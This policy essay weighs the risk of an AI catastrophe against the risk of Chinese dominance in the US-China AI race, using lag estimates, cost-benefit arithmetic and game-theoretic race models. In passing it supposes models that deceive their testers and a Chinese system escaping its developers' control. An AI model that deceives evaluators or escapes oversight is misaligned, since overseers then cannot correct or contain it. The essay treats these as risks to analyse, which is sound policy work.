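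China might not be able to double it so quickly with its own chips. In June 2026 the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published testimony that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading designer, and that Huawei's newest chip still falls short of one Nvidia introduced in 2022. The witness also cited an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He or she was arguing for tighter export controls, but the USCC reached a similar judgment in its November 2026 report. Its members call the gap in computing power significant and attribute it mainly to American restrictions on chip exports, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

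By late 2026 the United States and its partners appeared to meet the NSCAI's target too. Taiwan's TSMC was mass-producing chips with a 2-nanometer process, while SMIC, China's best manufacturer, was using processes closer to 7 or 5 nanometers. The commissioners also wanted several sources of the most advanced chips inside the United States, but TSMC, the company with the clearest lead, is Taiwanese.

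A large lead in computing power produces a much smaller lead in models. Luong compares the largest training runs for which 2025 figures are public and finds that xAI used more than 30 times as much computation for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. If models improved in proportion to computation, Chinese developers would be years behind.

China leads in some aspects of deployment. Luong found that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the platform. In January 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on one general index. American companies also use Chinese models, and the House committees asked Airbnb and DoorDash why they do. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns Americans against fixating on the factors behind their present lead, because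 China will compete where it is strongest.

The difference between these measures also explains why the USCC's 2024 report, in a phrase that people quote, called the United States and China "neck-and-neck". The phrase referred to critical and emerging technologies as a group, including quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The same list of findings put the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and China ahead in batteries and electric vehicles. The two countries can be level across the whole group even if the United States leads in AI.

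### What China's government and companies want

None of these figures shows what China intends, because a government can want AGI without having the chips to build it, or have little interest in AGI while companies in its country build it.

Beijing's official plans mainly aim to spread the use of AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with uses in factories, hospitals, transport, public administration and the armed forces. Its "AI+" program of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials can meet those targets with ordinary models, which fits Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI.

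Some Chinese companies, by contrast, say they are pursuing AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal, and later that year he called it a step toward superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has also said his company is aiming for AGI. Few people in Washington dismiss similar promises from American companies, whose executives have the same reasons to impress investors and recruits.

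State support for these companies could also suggest that China is racing. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with money from state funds and state-owned shareholders, and with subsidized computing power. The committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which could mean the government has begun to see them as strategic assets. And China may talk about factories and hospitals because it doesn't yet have enough chips to compete for anything bigger. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to scarcity.

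Good evidence also supports the other reading, that China is not racing to build AGI. Chinese companies publish the weights of models close to their best, and a government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the century would be unlikely to allow that. Some spending estimates support this reading too. Luong cites estimates that China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in AI in 2025, about a ninth of what four American companies spent, and that the Chinese figure would stay flat in 2026. But other estimates are much higher. Bank of America put China's total for 2025 at up to $98 billion, and Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection of $102 billion for its major companies in 2026. The shortage of chips also limits what Chinese companies can usefully buy, so they might spend little even if China were racing.

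American intelligence assessments don't settle whether China is racing to build AGI. The agencies' March 2026 annual threat assessment names China as the most prominent competitor in AI, according to *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). In the previous year's assessment, the agencies judged that China wanted to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A country could gain that influence by selling cheap models to much of the world, without building AGI.

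China's safety rules are a further sign that its government will accept some delay. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer most chatbots to the Chinese public. The United States has no such national requirement for general-purpose models. The Chinese checks deal largely with political content, though, and don't clearly cover weights that a company posts for foreigners to download. At least one Chinese company has also chosen a short delay, which a company in an all-out race would not have done. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

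In practice the safeguards are weak. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did, and that it never refused to help develop a working attack on software.

The evidence best fits the view that the Chinese government wants AI used in every industry, while Chinese companies, some with state support, want to build AGI. American officials should therefore expect a Chinese AGI some months after an American one, whatever Beijing's own plans are. They have less reason to think that Beijing is already doing all it can to build AGI first, though it might start to if it came to believe that being first would be decisive.

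### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, that the United States should reach superintelligence before China, partly because a large lead would leave a margin for safety. A project two years ahead could stop for some months when tests show a problem and still finish first, but if the lead were only two months, the people running it would be tempted to carry on.

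Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in September 2026. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects that didn't slow down would pull ahead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough. Qian put the question to people in Washington and got no clear answer. If nobody names a number in advance, every lead will look too small to justify slowing down.

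Suppose the American lead is four months and China's progress doesn't depend on America's. If American companies find that their newest models deceive testers and stop training for two months, they will still be two months ahead when they resume. That pause is twice as long as the 30 days that Trump's June order allows for government testing. If they stop for six months, they will be two months behind.

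If the American lead is *L* months and China works at *s* times its usual speed during a pause of *P* months, the remaining lead is *L* − *sP* months. In the example *s* is 1, so the longest pause that doesn't put China ahead is four months.

The tests give a range of four to eight months for *L*, so the six-month pause could end with either China or the United States two months ahead, and nobody could be sure beforehand which.

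A two-month Chinese lead would also not amount to dominance unless China could sustain it, and American companies would still have far more computing power to help them catch up.

Qian argues that several Chinese strengths would matter little during a short pause. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into better models. Chinese-born AI researchers are also not leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. The argument holds for a pause of a few months, but it would be much less reassuring for one of several years, because China could build chip factories in that time.

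### When China's progress depends on America's

The example assumed that Chinese developers would keep their usual speed while Americans stood still. The House committees give a reason to doubt this. After a seven-month investigation, they concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

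Distillation is common and often legitimate, but the committees say major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to get around American companies' limits. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation in September 2026. China's embassy called such allegations against Moonshot AI entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan.

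Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the American advantage in computing power alone would produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation, a way of copying American models, halves it to about six and a half. But DeepSeek has done more than copy. According to Luong, it helped popularize a design, now used in most leading models, in which only the relevant parts of a model work on each question.

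The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training on another model's answers) may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at building attacks. American companies block many requests for such help, so there would be fewer good answers to copy. A model trained this way could then look strong in most subjects and weak in those where American safeguards work.

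How much this dependence helps a country that pauses depends on when Chinese developers run out of new models to copy. Suppose they move at half speed once that happens. If Americans stop training but keep selling access to their best models, Chinese developers can keep copying at full speed until they catch up, and will slow down only then. If Americans had never let the public use those models, the slowdown would start on the first day of the pause.

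| With a four-month American lead | After a two-month pause | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its usual speed | US ahead by 2 months | China ahead by 2 months |
| China copies at full speed until it draws level, then moves at half speed | US ahead by 2 months | China ahead by 1 month |
| China moves at half speed from the first day | US ahead by 3 months | US ahead by 1 month |

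China's dependence on copying American models mostly limits how far it could get ahead. This dependence protects the American lead only if Chinese developers cannot access the models worth copying. American companies could restrict access by continuing to train new models but delaying their public release, which would give testers more time and Chinese developers less to learn from. But the companies would lose sales, and the delay would not protect against losing control of a model inside the company.

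### Widening the lead without speeding up

The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing China down, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged in 2025. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

These controls have limited China's computing power. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that China still can't make enough of the most advanced AI chips, or make them well enough, and has to rely on computing power rented abroad. Renting also lets Chinese companies get around the controls. They used Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia, according to UA.News, and the Commerce Department didn't issue a rule to stop this until November 2026. The H200 sales that the administration approved in December 2025 gave them another way to get Nvidia chips.

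It is harder to show that the controls have kept Chinese models behind. UK AISI measured a lag in hacking ability of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026, so the gap narrowed while the controls were in force. Supporters of the controls can reply that the gap would have narrowed faster without them, which is plausible but hard to test. The House select committee blames gaps in policy and enforcement. That may be right, but it means a small lag is a reason for stricter controls, when a large one would have counted as proof that they work.

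Controls also have side effects. Luong writes that the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to experiment with more efficient designs. She also points out that controls on training chips do little to stop China from collecting data by using AI in its factories, and that this data may become a separate advantage.

Model security addresses theft, which chip controls don't prevent. Stealing a finished model would erase the American lead in models even if China still lacked chips. To make distillation harder, companies can check who their customers are, close suspicious accounts and hide the reasoning behind a model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee wants companies and agencies to share information about such attacks and the government to punish those responsible.

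If the Institute for Progress is right, ending distillation completely would double the American lead to 13 months, and the United States would still be seven months ahead after a six-month pause. No company that sells answers to millions of people can stop all copying, but even partial success would help. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that stricter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could push the Chinese lag to as much as nine months, one month more than CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026.

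## Comparing the loss from a catastrophe with the loss from Chinese dominance

A lead of four to eight months limits how long American developers could pause without falling behind. But whether a pause would be worth the risk depends on how much it would change the chances of a catastrophe and of Chinese dominance, and on how bad each would be. The NSCAI, the USCC and the White House never put the two losses into one calculation. The calculation is short, and a government can do it even if it counts only harm to its own citizens.

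### The break-even ratio

A slower path is better when the fall in the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is larger than the rise in the chance of Chinese dominance, multiplied by the loss that would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4% and raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 10% to 15%. Slowing down would then be better only if a catastrophe were more than five times as bad as Chinese dominance, because the chance of dominance would rise by five percentage points while the chance of a catastrophe would fall by one.

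This comparison depends only on how much a slower pace would change the chance of each outcome. If someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% but thinks a slower pace wouldn't lower it, the comparison gives them no reason to slow down. Someone who thinks a slower pace would cut the chance from 2% to 1% has exactly as much reason to slow down as the person in the example.

The table changes one number at a time.

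| Change to the example | How many times worse than dominance a catastrophe must be |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Slowing down cuts catastrophe to 2% instead of 4% | 1.7 |
| Slowing down cuts catastrophe only to 4.9% | 50 |
| Slowing down raises dominance to 11% instead of 15% | 1 |
| Slowing down raises dominance to 25% | 15 |
| Delay also has a certain cost, worth 2% of the cost of dominance | 7 |

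The last row represents benefits, such as new medicines, that would arrive later. Even a small loss matters if it is certain, because the other losses are multiplied by a low probability.

The fall in the chance of catastrophe is probably the hardest number to estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race in *Against racing to AGI*, but set out an argument that the fall would be small. According to this argument, safety researchers need highly capable models to study, and may soon need them as assistants, so slower AI development would also slow safety research. The argument is plausible for research on future systems, but weaker for a pause to test an existing model, since the testers would have access to that model throughout.

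### What a catastrophe would cost

Federal agencies already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the "value of a statistical life" in this example is $10 million. The EPA adds that this isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

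The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, updated 2026). The health department's central figure is almost the same, but its range runs from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026).

Two researchers have applied this method to disasters that could kill most of humanity. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reason as follows:

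1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one.
2. Cutting the chance of such an event by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
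4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

They compare this with a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. The package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government counts only the benefits to Americans already alive, who would receive about 80% of the total. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how much future generations matter.

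The package doesn't include slowing AI down, and its price doesn't account for Chinese gains. The 0.1-point cut in risk is also a judgment. The authors cautiously guess that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand ways the decade might go. Their method can show what a given cut in risk is worth, but it can't estimate how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

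At $14.2 million a life and without discounting, the catastrophe in the invented example would cost about $2.6 quadrillion. Cutting its probability by one percentage point is therefore worth about $26 trillion to Americans, a little less than the country produces in a year.

Agencies usually apply this method to far smaller changes in risk. Here, a one-point cut in risk would be worth about $79,000 to each American, more than many people could pay, which suggests the total is too high. But the total also omits the suffering of the survivors, the collapse of the country around them, and the harm from a loss of control that leaves people alive but powerless.

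The assumed size of the catastrophe affects the comparison more than the dollar value assigned to each life. An engineered virus that killed a million Americans would also count as a catastrophe, but at $14.2 million a life it would cost about $14 trillion, some 180 times less. Two officials could agree that the risk of catastrophe is 5% and reach opposite conclusions because one is imagining the virus and the other the end of most human life.

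Some officials prefer not to put a number on such uncertain harms. In January 2026 the EPA stopped assigning a monetary value to certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that these effects then have no monetary value in the agency's analysis. Leaving a loss out of a strategy document has a similar effect. The USCC's commissioners did not say that losing control of AGI would be harmless, but their proposal gives no reason to move more slowly.

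### What Chinese dominance would cost

Chinese dominance could cost Americans income, security and freedom, and these losses differ in how far the country could reverse them.

Lost income is the easiest loss to estimate in dollars. If American companies lost so many markets that national income was 5% lower for 20 years, the loss would be about $30 trillion before discounting. It would be largely reversible, because companies can copy better products, win back customers and enter new industries, although some towns and careers would not recover.

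Losing security might mean China could force the United States out of Asia or defeat it in a war. Officials can put a dollar value on the deaths, at $14.2 million each, but not on the fear of further attacks or the concessions that fear might produce. The deaths would be permanent, but the United States could rebuild its forces over a decade or two as long as its nuclear weapons still deterred an invasion.

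In the worst case of Chinese dominance, Americans lose freedom, and Beijing has a say in what they may publish or who may govern them. This loss may also be the hardest to reverse, because a government with very good surveillance can find its opponents before they organize.

Most of the disagreement about how to value the loss from Chinese dominance concerns freedom. Economists infer the value of a life from everyday choices, such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work, but nobody makes similar choices that slightly raise or lower the risk of foreign rule. Many people have risked death in war for their country's freedom, but governments forced many soldiers to fight, and the service of those soldiers doesn't show how much they valued it. An estimate would also depend on what Chinese leaders would do with their advantage, which they may not know themselves. For these reasons,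 and because "dominance" can mean anything from lost sales to foreign rule, there is no accepted figure.

One way to compare the losses without the missing price is to measure both in lives. In the catastrophe Shulman and Thornley describe, the average American loses at least five-ninths of a life. With a break-even ratio of five, slowing down is worthwhile if each American would lose less than one-ninth of a life under Chinese dominance. The dollar value of a life cancels out, so doubling it would not change the decision.

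Suppose that life under Chinese dominance would be a fifth worse for every American. A 40-year-old has about 41 years left, according to Kearsley. If dominance lasts ten years, she loses the equivalent of two years, or about a twentieth of her remaining life. That is less than a ninth, so the country should slow down. If dominance lasts for the rest of her life, she loses a fifth, which is more than a ninth, so the country should not slow down. Whether to slow down can therefore depend on how long dominance would last, even when people agree about how bad each year would be.

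The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether AI would give the winner a permanent advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that losing the race would be much less frightening if the winner couldn't dominate everyone else, because the losers might catch up. An official who wants to justify a race needs to show that dominance would last, which the USCC's commissioners did not do.

### A catastrophe caused by a Chinese system

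A virus designed with a Chinese model could kill Americans, and so could a Chinese system that escaped its developers' control. Slowing AI work in the United States might make such a disaster more likely if it let less careful developers take the lead.

Suppose an American slowdown raises the chance of a catastrophe caused by a Chinese system by *x* percentage points. In the example, the total chance of catastrophe then falls by 1 − *x* points, and the break-even ratio becomes 5/(1 − *x*). If *x* is 0.5, a catastrophe must be ten times as bad as dominance for slowing down to be worthwhile. If *x* is 0.8, it must be 25 times as bad. If *x* is 1 or more, slowing down is not worthwhile, however bad a catastrophe would be.

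A positive *x* therefore favors speed, and CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build a working attack is some reason to expect *x* to be positive. But a pause shorter than the American lead would not put a Chinese system ahead, so *x* should be close to zero for short pauses. It could even be negative if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because slower American progress would leave them less to copy. With *x* at −0.5, the break-even ratio falls to 3.3.

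Even if the United States reaches AGI first, a system that a Chinese company builds six months later can still cause a disaster. The American lead could prevent that only if the United States used those six months to build defenses or stop the Chinese project.

### How a race changes the choice of safety

So far the probabilities have been fixed, but in a race they depend partly on how much each side fears losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this.

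In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster, no matter how careful the losers were.

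A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A disaster is therefore 1/*e* times as bad as a rival's safe win, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is five times as bad as Chinese dominance has an enmity of 0.2.

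Suppose that no team knows how able any team is, including itself. A team that trims its precautions is a little more likely to win, but its victory is also a little more likely to end in disaster. The two effects balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

where *s* is the safety level, *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is how widely ability varies. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

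The table applies the model's formulas to two teams, with *μ* set at 0.5.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (losing is as bad as disaster) | 75% chance of disaster | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 (disaster is twice as bad) | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.2 (disaster is five times as bad) | 0% | 72% | 35% |

Nobody has measured *μ* for real AI developers, so these percentages are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects is still informative. In the model, less enmity always means more safety, so politicians who describe a rival's victory as the end of the world may make their own side's systems more dangerous. More teams usually increase the danger too, and the American race includes several companies, not one national team. With an enmity of 0.2 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance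 of disaster from zero to 50%.

Knowledge of ability makes disaster more likely because a team that learns its own ability is low also learns that it can win only by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's ability is public, the leader takes full precautions only if its margin over the second team is at least *e*, and takes fewer if the margin is smaller. Because of public tests and rankings, today's developers are closer to the last column of the table than to the first.

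Later work qualifies this result. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that learning how capable rivals are can reduce the danger if they turn out to be far apart, and increase it if they are close. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers a different kind of information, whether a rival has stopped. It models two firms that would each like to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because either can stop and expect the other to follow. If the news travels very slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain.

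People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and brought a larger immediate reward, but it added to the player's own risk. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behavior both contributed to unsafe choices, and players' willingness to take risks did not fully explain them. In the game, however, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both sides.

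### Whether a race defeats itself

The Oxford model assumes that the teams will race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question the decision to race for superintelligence. They accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of American democracy.

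Katzke and Futerman warn of war, a danger similar to the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, but they tie it to nuclear weapons. A decisive advantage would have to defeat China's nuclear deterrent, so Beijing might risk even a war to stop the project. The United States could avoid this in only a few ways, and each has a problem. If Beijing doesn't understand what is at stake, there is no rival to race. If the United States tries to keep the project secret, it will probably fail. If Beijing holds back because it expects to win, the race must be close, and the United States no longer has the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

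Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who believes AI could provide a decisive advantage should consider it more likely. A system that provided such an advantage could defeat any army, including the American one. The advantage would also probably require a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and sudden jumps make control hardest.

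If the United States avoids war and keeps control of the system, the company, official or agency in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. An American victory could therefore destroy the freedom it was meant to protect. In the invented example, slowing down might replace five points of American victory with five points of Chinese dominance. If one in five of those victories would have ended in an equally bad dictatorship at home, slowing down adds only four points of lost freedom, and the break-even ratio drops from five to four.

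The authors conclude from these dangers that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 89% likely to race. But this threshold depends heavily on how much better it is to hold back together than to race alone. If holding back together were worth only 3, a country should race if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to.

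The best reply is that Washington controls only what Americans do, so it can't choose for both countries to hold back. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country should race if its rival is racing. In one of their examples, a country that cares only about its own survival sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the country holds back. It considers the two results equally bad, so it builds the system because that risk is smaller.

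That example leaves out war and dictatorship at home, the two other dangers in the paper's argument. If going ahead added more than ten points to the risk of those, the country should wait. So a race is self-defeating only if the added dangers are large enough. The paper makes this plausible but doesn't measure the dangers.

Another reply is that Beijing, unlike some Chinese companies, doesn't seem to be racing for AGI, so it might see too little at stake to attack. But Beijing could change its mind if the US declared that it was racing.

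The break-even ratio depends greatly on what the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A country that pauses runs no such risk but is less likely to win. The table uses the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. It shows how many times worse a catastrophe must be than losing the race for pausing to be the better choice.

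| Position in the race | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| Ahead, with a 73% chance of winning if both act alike | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Behind, with a 27% chance | 3.8 | 14.4 |

When the two countries are level in the race, someone who thinks a catastrophe is five times as bad as Chinese dominance should pause if China pauses and race if China races. A country that is ahead has more reason to pause, because it would probably win anyway. The American lead is therefore a reason for caution, at least in this model, although politicians more often treat caution as a waste of that lead.

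The paper is a preprint, and some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. The model also assumes that a country that pauses faces no risk from its own system, which favors pausing. But it leaves out the war that Katzke and Futerman fear, and including it would strengthen the case against racing.

Belief about a rival can be enough to cause a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are sensible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be right against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that American choices affect what China does.

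### What each document asks a reader to believe

The way the NSCAI weighs competition against safety rests on the least unusual beliefs, mainly because it concerns the use of systems that already exist. The Action Plan's approach depends on how much safety the country can get without a mandatory delay. If research and voluntary tests catch most dangers, such a delay adds little safety.

The USCC's way of weighing the two losses requires its supporters to assume the most. They must believe that Chinese dominance would be permanent and that the speed of the race has little effect on the chance of catastrophe. These beliefs conflict because the rapid improvement that would make AGI decisive would also make it harder to control. Supporters could avoid the conflict by arguing that a Chinese AGI would be at least as dangerous as an American one and would arrive first if Americans slowed down.

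The numbers in the table are invented, like those in the first example, and the documents contain no equivalents.

| Document | Beliefs about probabilities | Beliefs about costs | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Testing prevents many failures and takes little time, but a long delay could lose a war | A failure of military AI can be as bad as a defeat | Testing cuts catastrophe by 1 point and raises dominance by 1, so it pays if catastrophe is the worse of the two |
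| USCC, 2024 | China is racing, coming second usually means domination, and slowing down prevents few catastrophes | Dominance is permanent and not vastly better than catastrophe | Slowing down cuts catastrophe by 0.1 points and raises dominance by 20, so racing is right unless catastrophe is more than 200 times as bad |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Research and voluntary tests remove most of the danger, and a mandatory delay would remove little more but cost much of the lead | Dominance lasts a long time, and most AI disasters would be limited | A mandatory delay cuts catastrophe by 0.2 points and raises dominance by 5, so leaving it out is right unless catastrophe is more than 25 times as bad |

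## What the documents propose to negotiate with China

In the invented example, slowing down alone cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and raised the chance of Chinese dominance by five. An agreement could improve both numbers, because China would slow down too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Beijing keeps its word, and the chance of dominance rises only if it cheats. The expected rise is then one point instead of five, so slowing down is worthwhile if a catastrophe is even slightly worse than Chinese dominance. If Chinese developers also became more careful, the chance of a catastrophe would fall by more than one point.

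What officials want to discuss with Beijing therefore shows whether they think the trade-off can be changed or only endured.

### Talks in the three documents

The NSCAI's final report proposed the most. It recommended that the United States declare that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek matching declarations from Russia and China. American policy already required the president's explicit authorization, so the declaration would not change policy. The American declaration was intended to make rivals less afraid of a surprise attack launched by a machine. The Biden administration included a similar commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

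The NSCAI also wanted talks on how AI could turn a crisis into a war. American and Russian officials already met in a Strategic Security Dialogue meant to prevent dangerous misunderstandings, but China had resisted an equivalent for nearly a decade. The NSCAI saw an opening because Chinese experts had joined unofficial talks on the safety of military AI. American officials would use the new channel to argue for rigorous testing and to compare views on how a conventional war might escalate. Domestic programs can't replace these talks because American testing can't find the faults in Chinese drones.

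The final report also proposes a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology. The two governments would look for problems to work on together, such as natural disasters, and raise complaints about each other's use of new technology.

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they doubted that governments could define the banned weapons without including useful ones, saw no way to check compliance, and expected Russia and China to break their promises. They also warned that joining a ban might make it harder for allies to fight alongside American forces.

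They thought the verification problem could be overcome, and asked the Defense and Energy departments to develop ways of showing another country that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details. They wrote that legally binding limits would probably need such methods.

The USCC's 2024 AGI proposal does not offer to negotiate with China, although American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI six months earlier. The commission came closest in 2025, when it asked for work on arms control for autonomous weapons, but that work was to be among allies.

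The Action Plan treats international bodies mainly as another place to compete. It says that groups such as the United Nations and the G7 have promoted burdensome rules, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce departments to use American influence in these bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian governments. This could keep bad standards out, but it does nothing to make Chinese laboratories more careful. The plan does not propose safety talks with Beijing.

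### The case against an agreement

Skeptics of an agreement can argue as follows:

1. China would cheat if it could gain by cheating.
2. The United States could not detect the cheating in time.
3. American companies would meanwhile keep to the agreement, because courts, reporters and their own employees would expose them if they didn't.
4. An agreement would therefore slow only the United States.

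The worry about cheating is most serious if AI would give the winner a permanent advantage, because the reward for cheating would be enormous. The same reward would also tempt the United States, and some people in China expect it to act in bad faith. Asia Times quotes a Chinese commentator named Chen, who says the United States will not compromise on access to technology and is using the talks to promote global rules that would hold other countries back. Countries that distrust each other can still reach an agreement if each can check what the other does, so the case for one depends mostly on whether they can detect cheating.

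The United States would need to detect cheating quickly relative to its lead, but detection wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose both countries promise to stop training more capable models, but China secretly continues at its usual speed. If the United States finds out after two months and resumes, a lead of four to eight months shrinks to between two and six. If it takes a year to find out, China is four to eight months ahead. The United States could therefore accept the risk of Chinese cheating if its intelligence agencies can detect it within about three months, because it would still be ahead when it resumed training.

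The claim that restraint would bind only Americans also depends on their being unable to withdraw. An agreement could let either side leave at short notice, and companies that had kept their chips and staff could restart quickly. One-sided restraint is also harmless when the United States would want it anyway.

### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had called for such a commitment three and a half years earlier, while acknowledging that it "would not be verifiable".

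Other countries would struggle to verify that a government keeps humans in control of launch decisions. The relevant software sits inside some of a country's most secret systems, and a government could show inspectors one version and install another. Foreign analysts can look for indirect signs, such as military doctrine or exercises in which officers practice passing on a launch order, but these would not reveal a switch that lets a computer take over.

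A country would gain little by secretly breaking a promise to keep a person in charge of its nuclear missiles. A machine that launches missiles automatically makes retaliation more certain, but it deters an enemy only if the enemy knows it exists. A hidden one adds the risk of an accidental nuclear war without deterring anyone. The United States also wants a person in charge of its own missiles whatever China does, so it loses nothing if it alone keeps the promise.

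The commissioners called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but their reasoning fits the trust dilemma better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if the other is honest, so a promise that nobody can check is nearly worthless. The commissioners argue that countries would have less reason to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others weren't building them. In that case a promise can help, because it gives each side some reason to stop fearing the other. They add in a footnote that leaders who trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order may want automation regardless, and that a political agreement is unlikely to change their minds.

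The promise also covers only the final decision. The commissioners wanted AI to help with early warning and with checking whether one sensor's alarm is false. If an AI system wrongly reported a hundred incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch, that would not break the promise, because a human would have authorized it.

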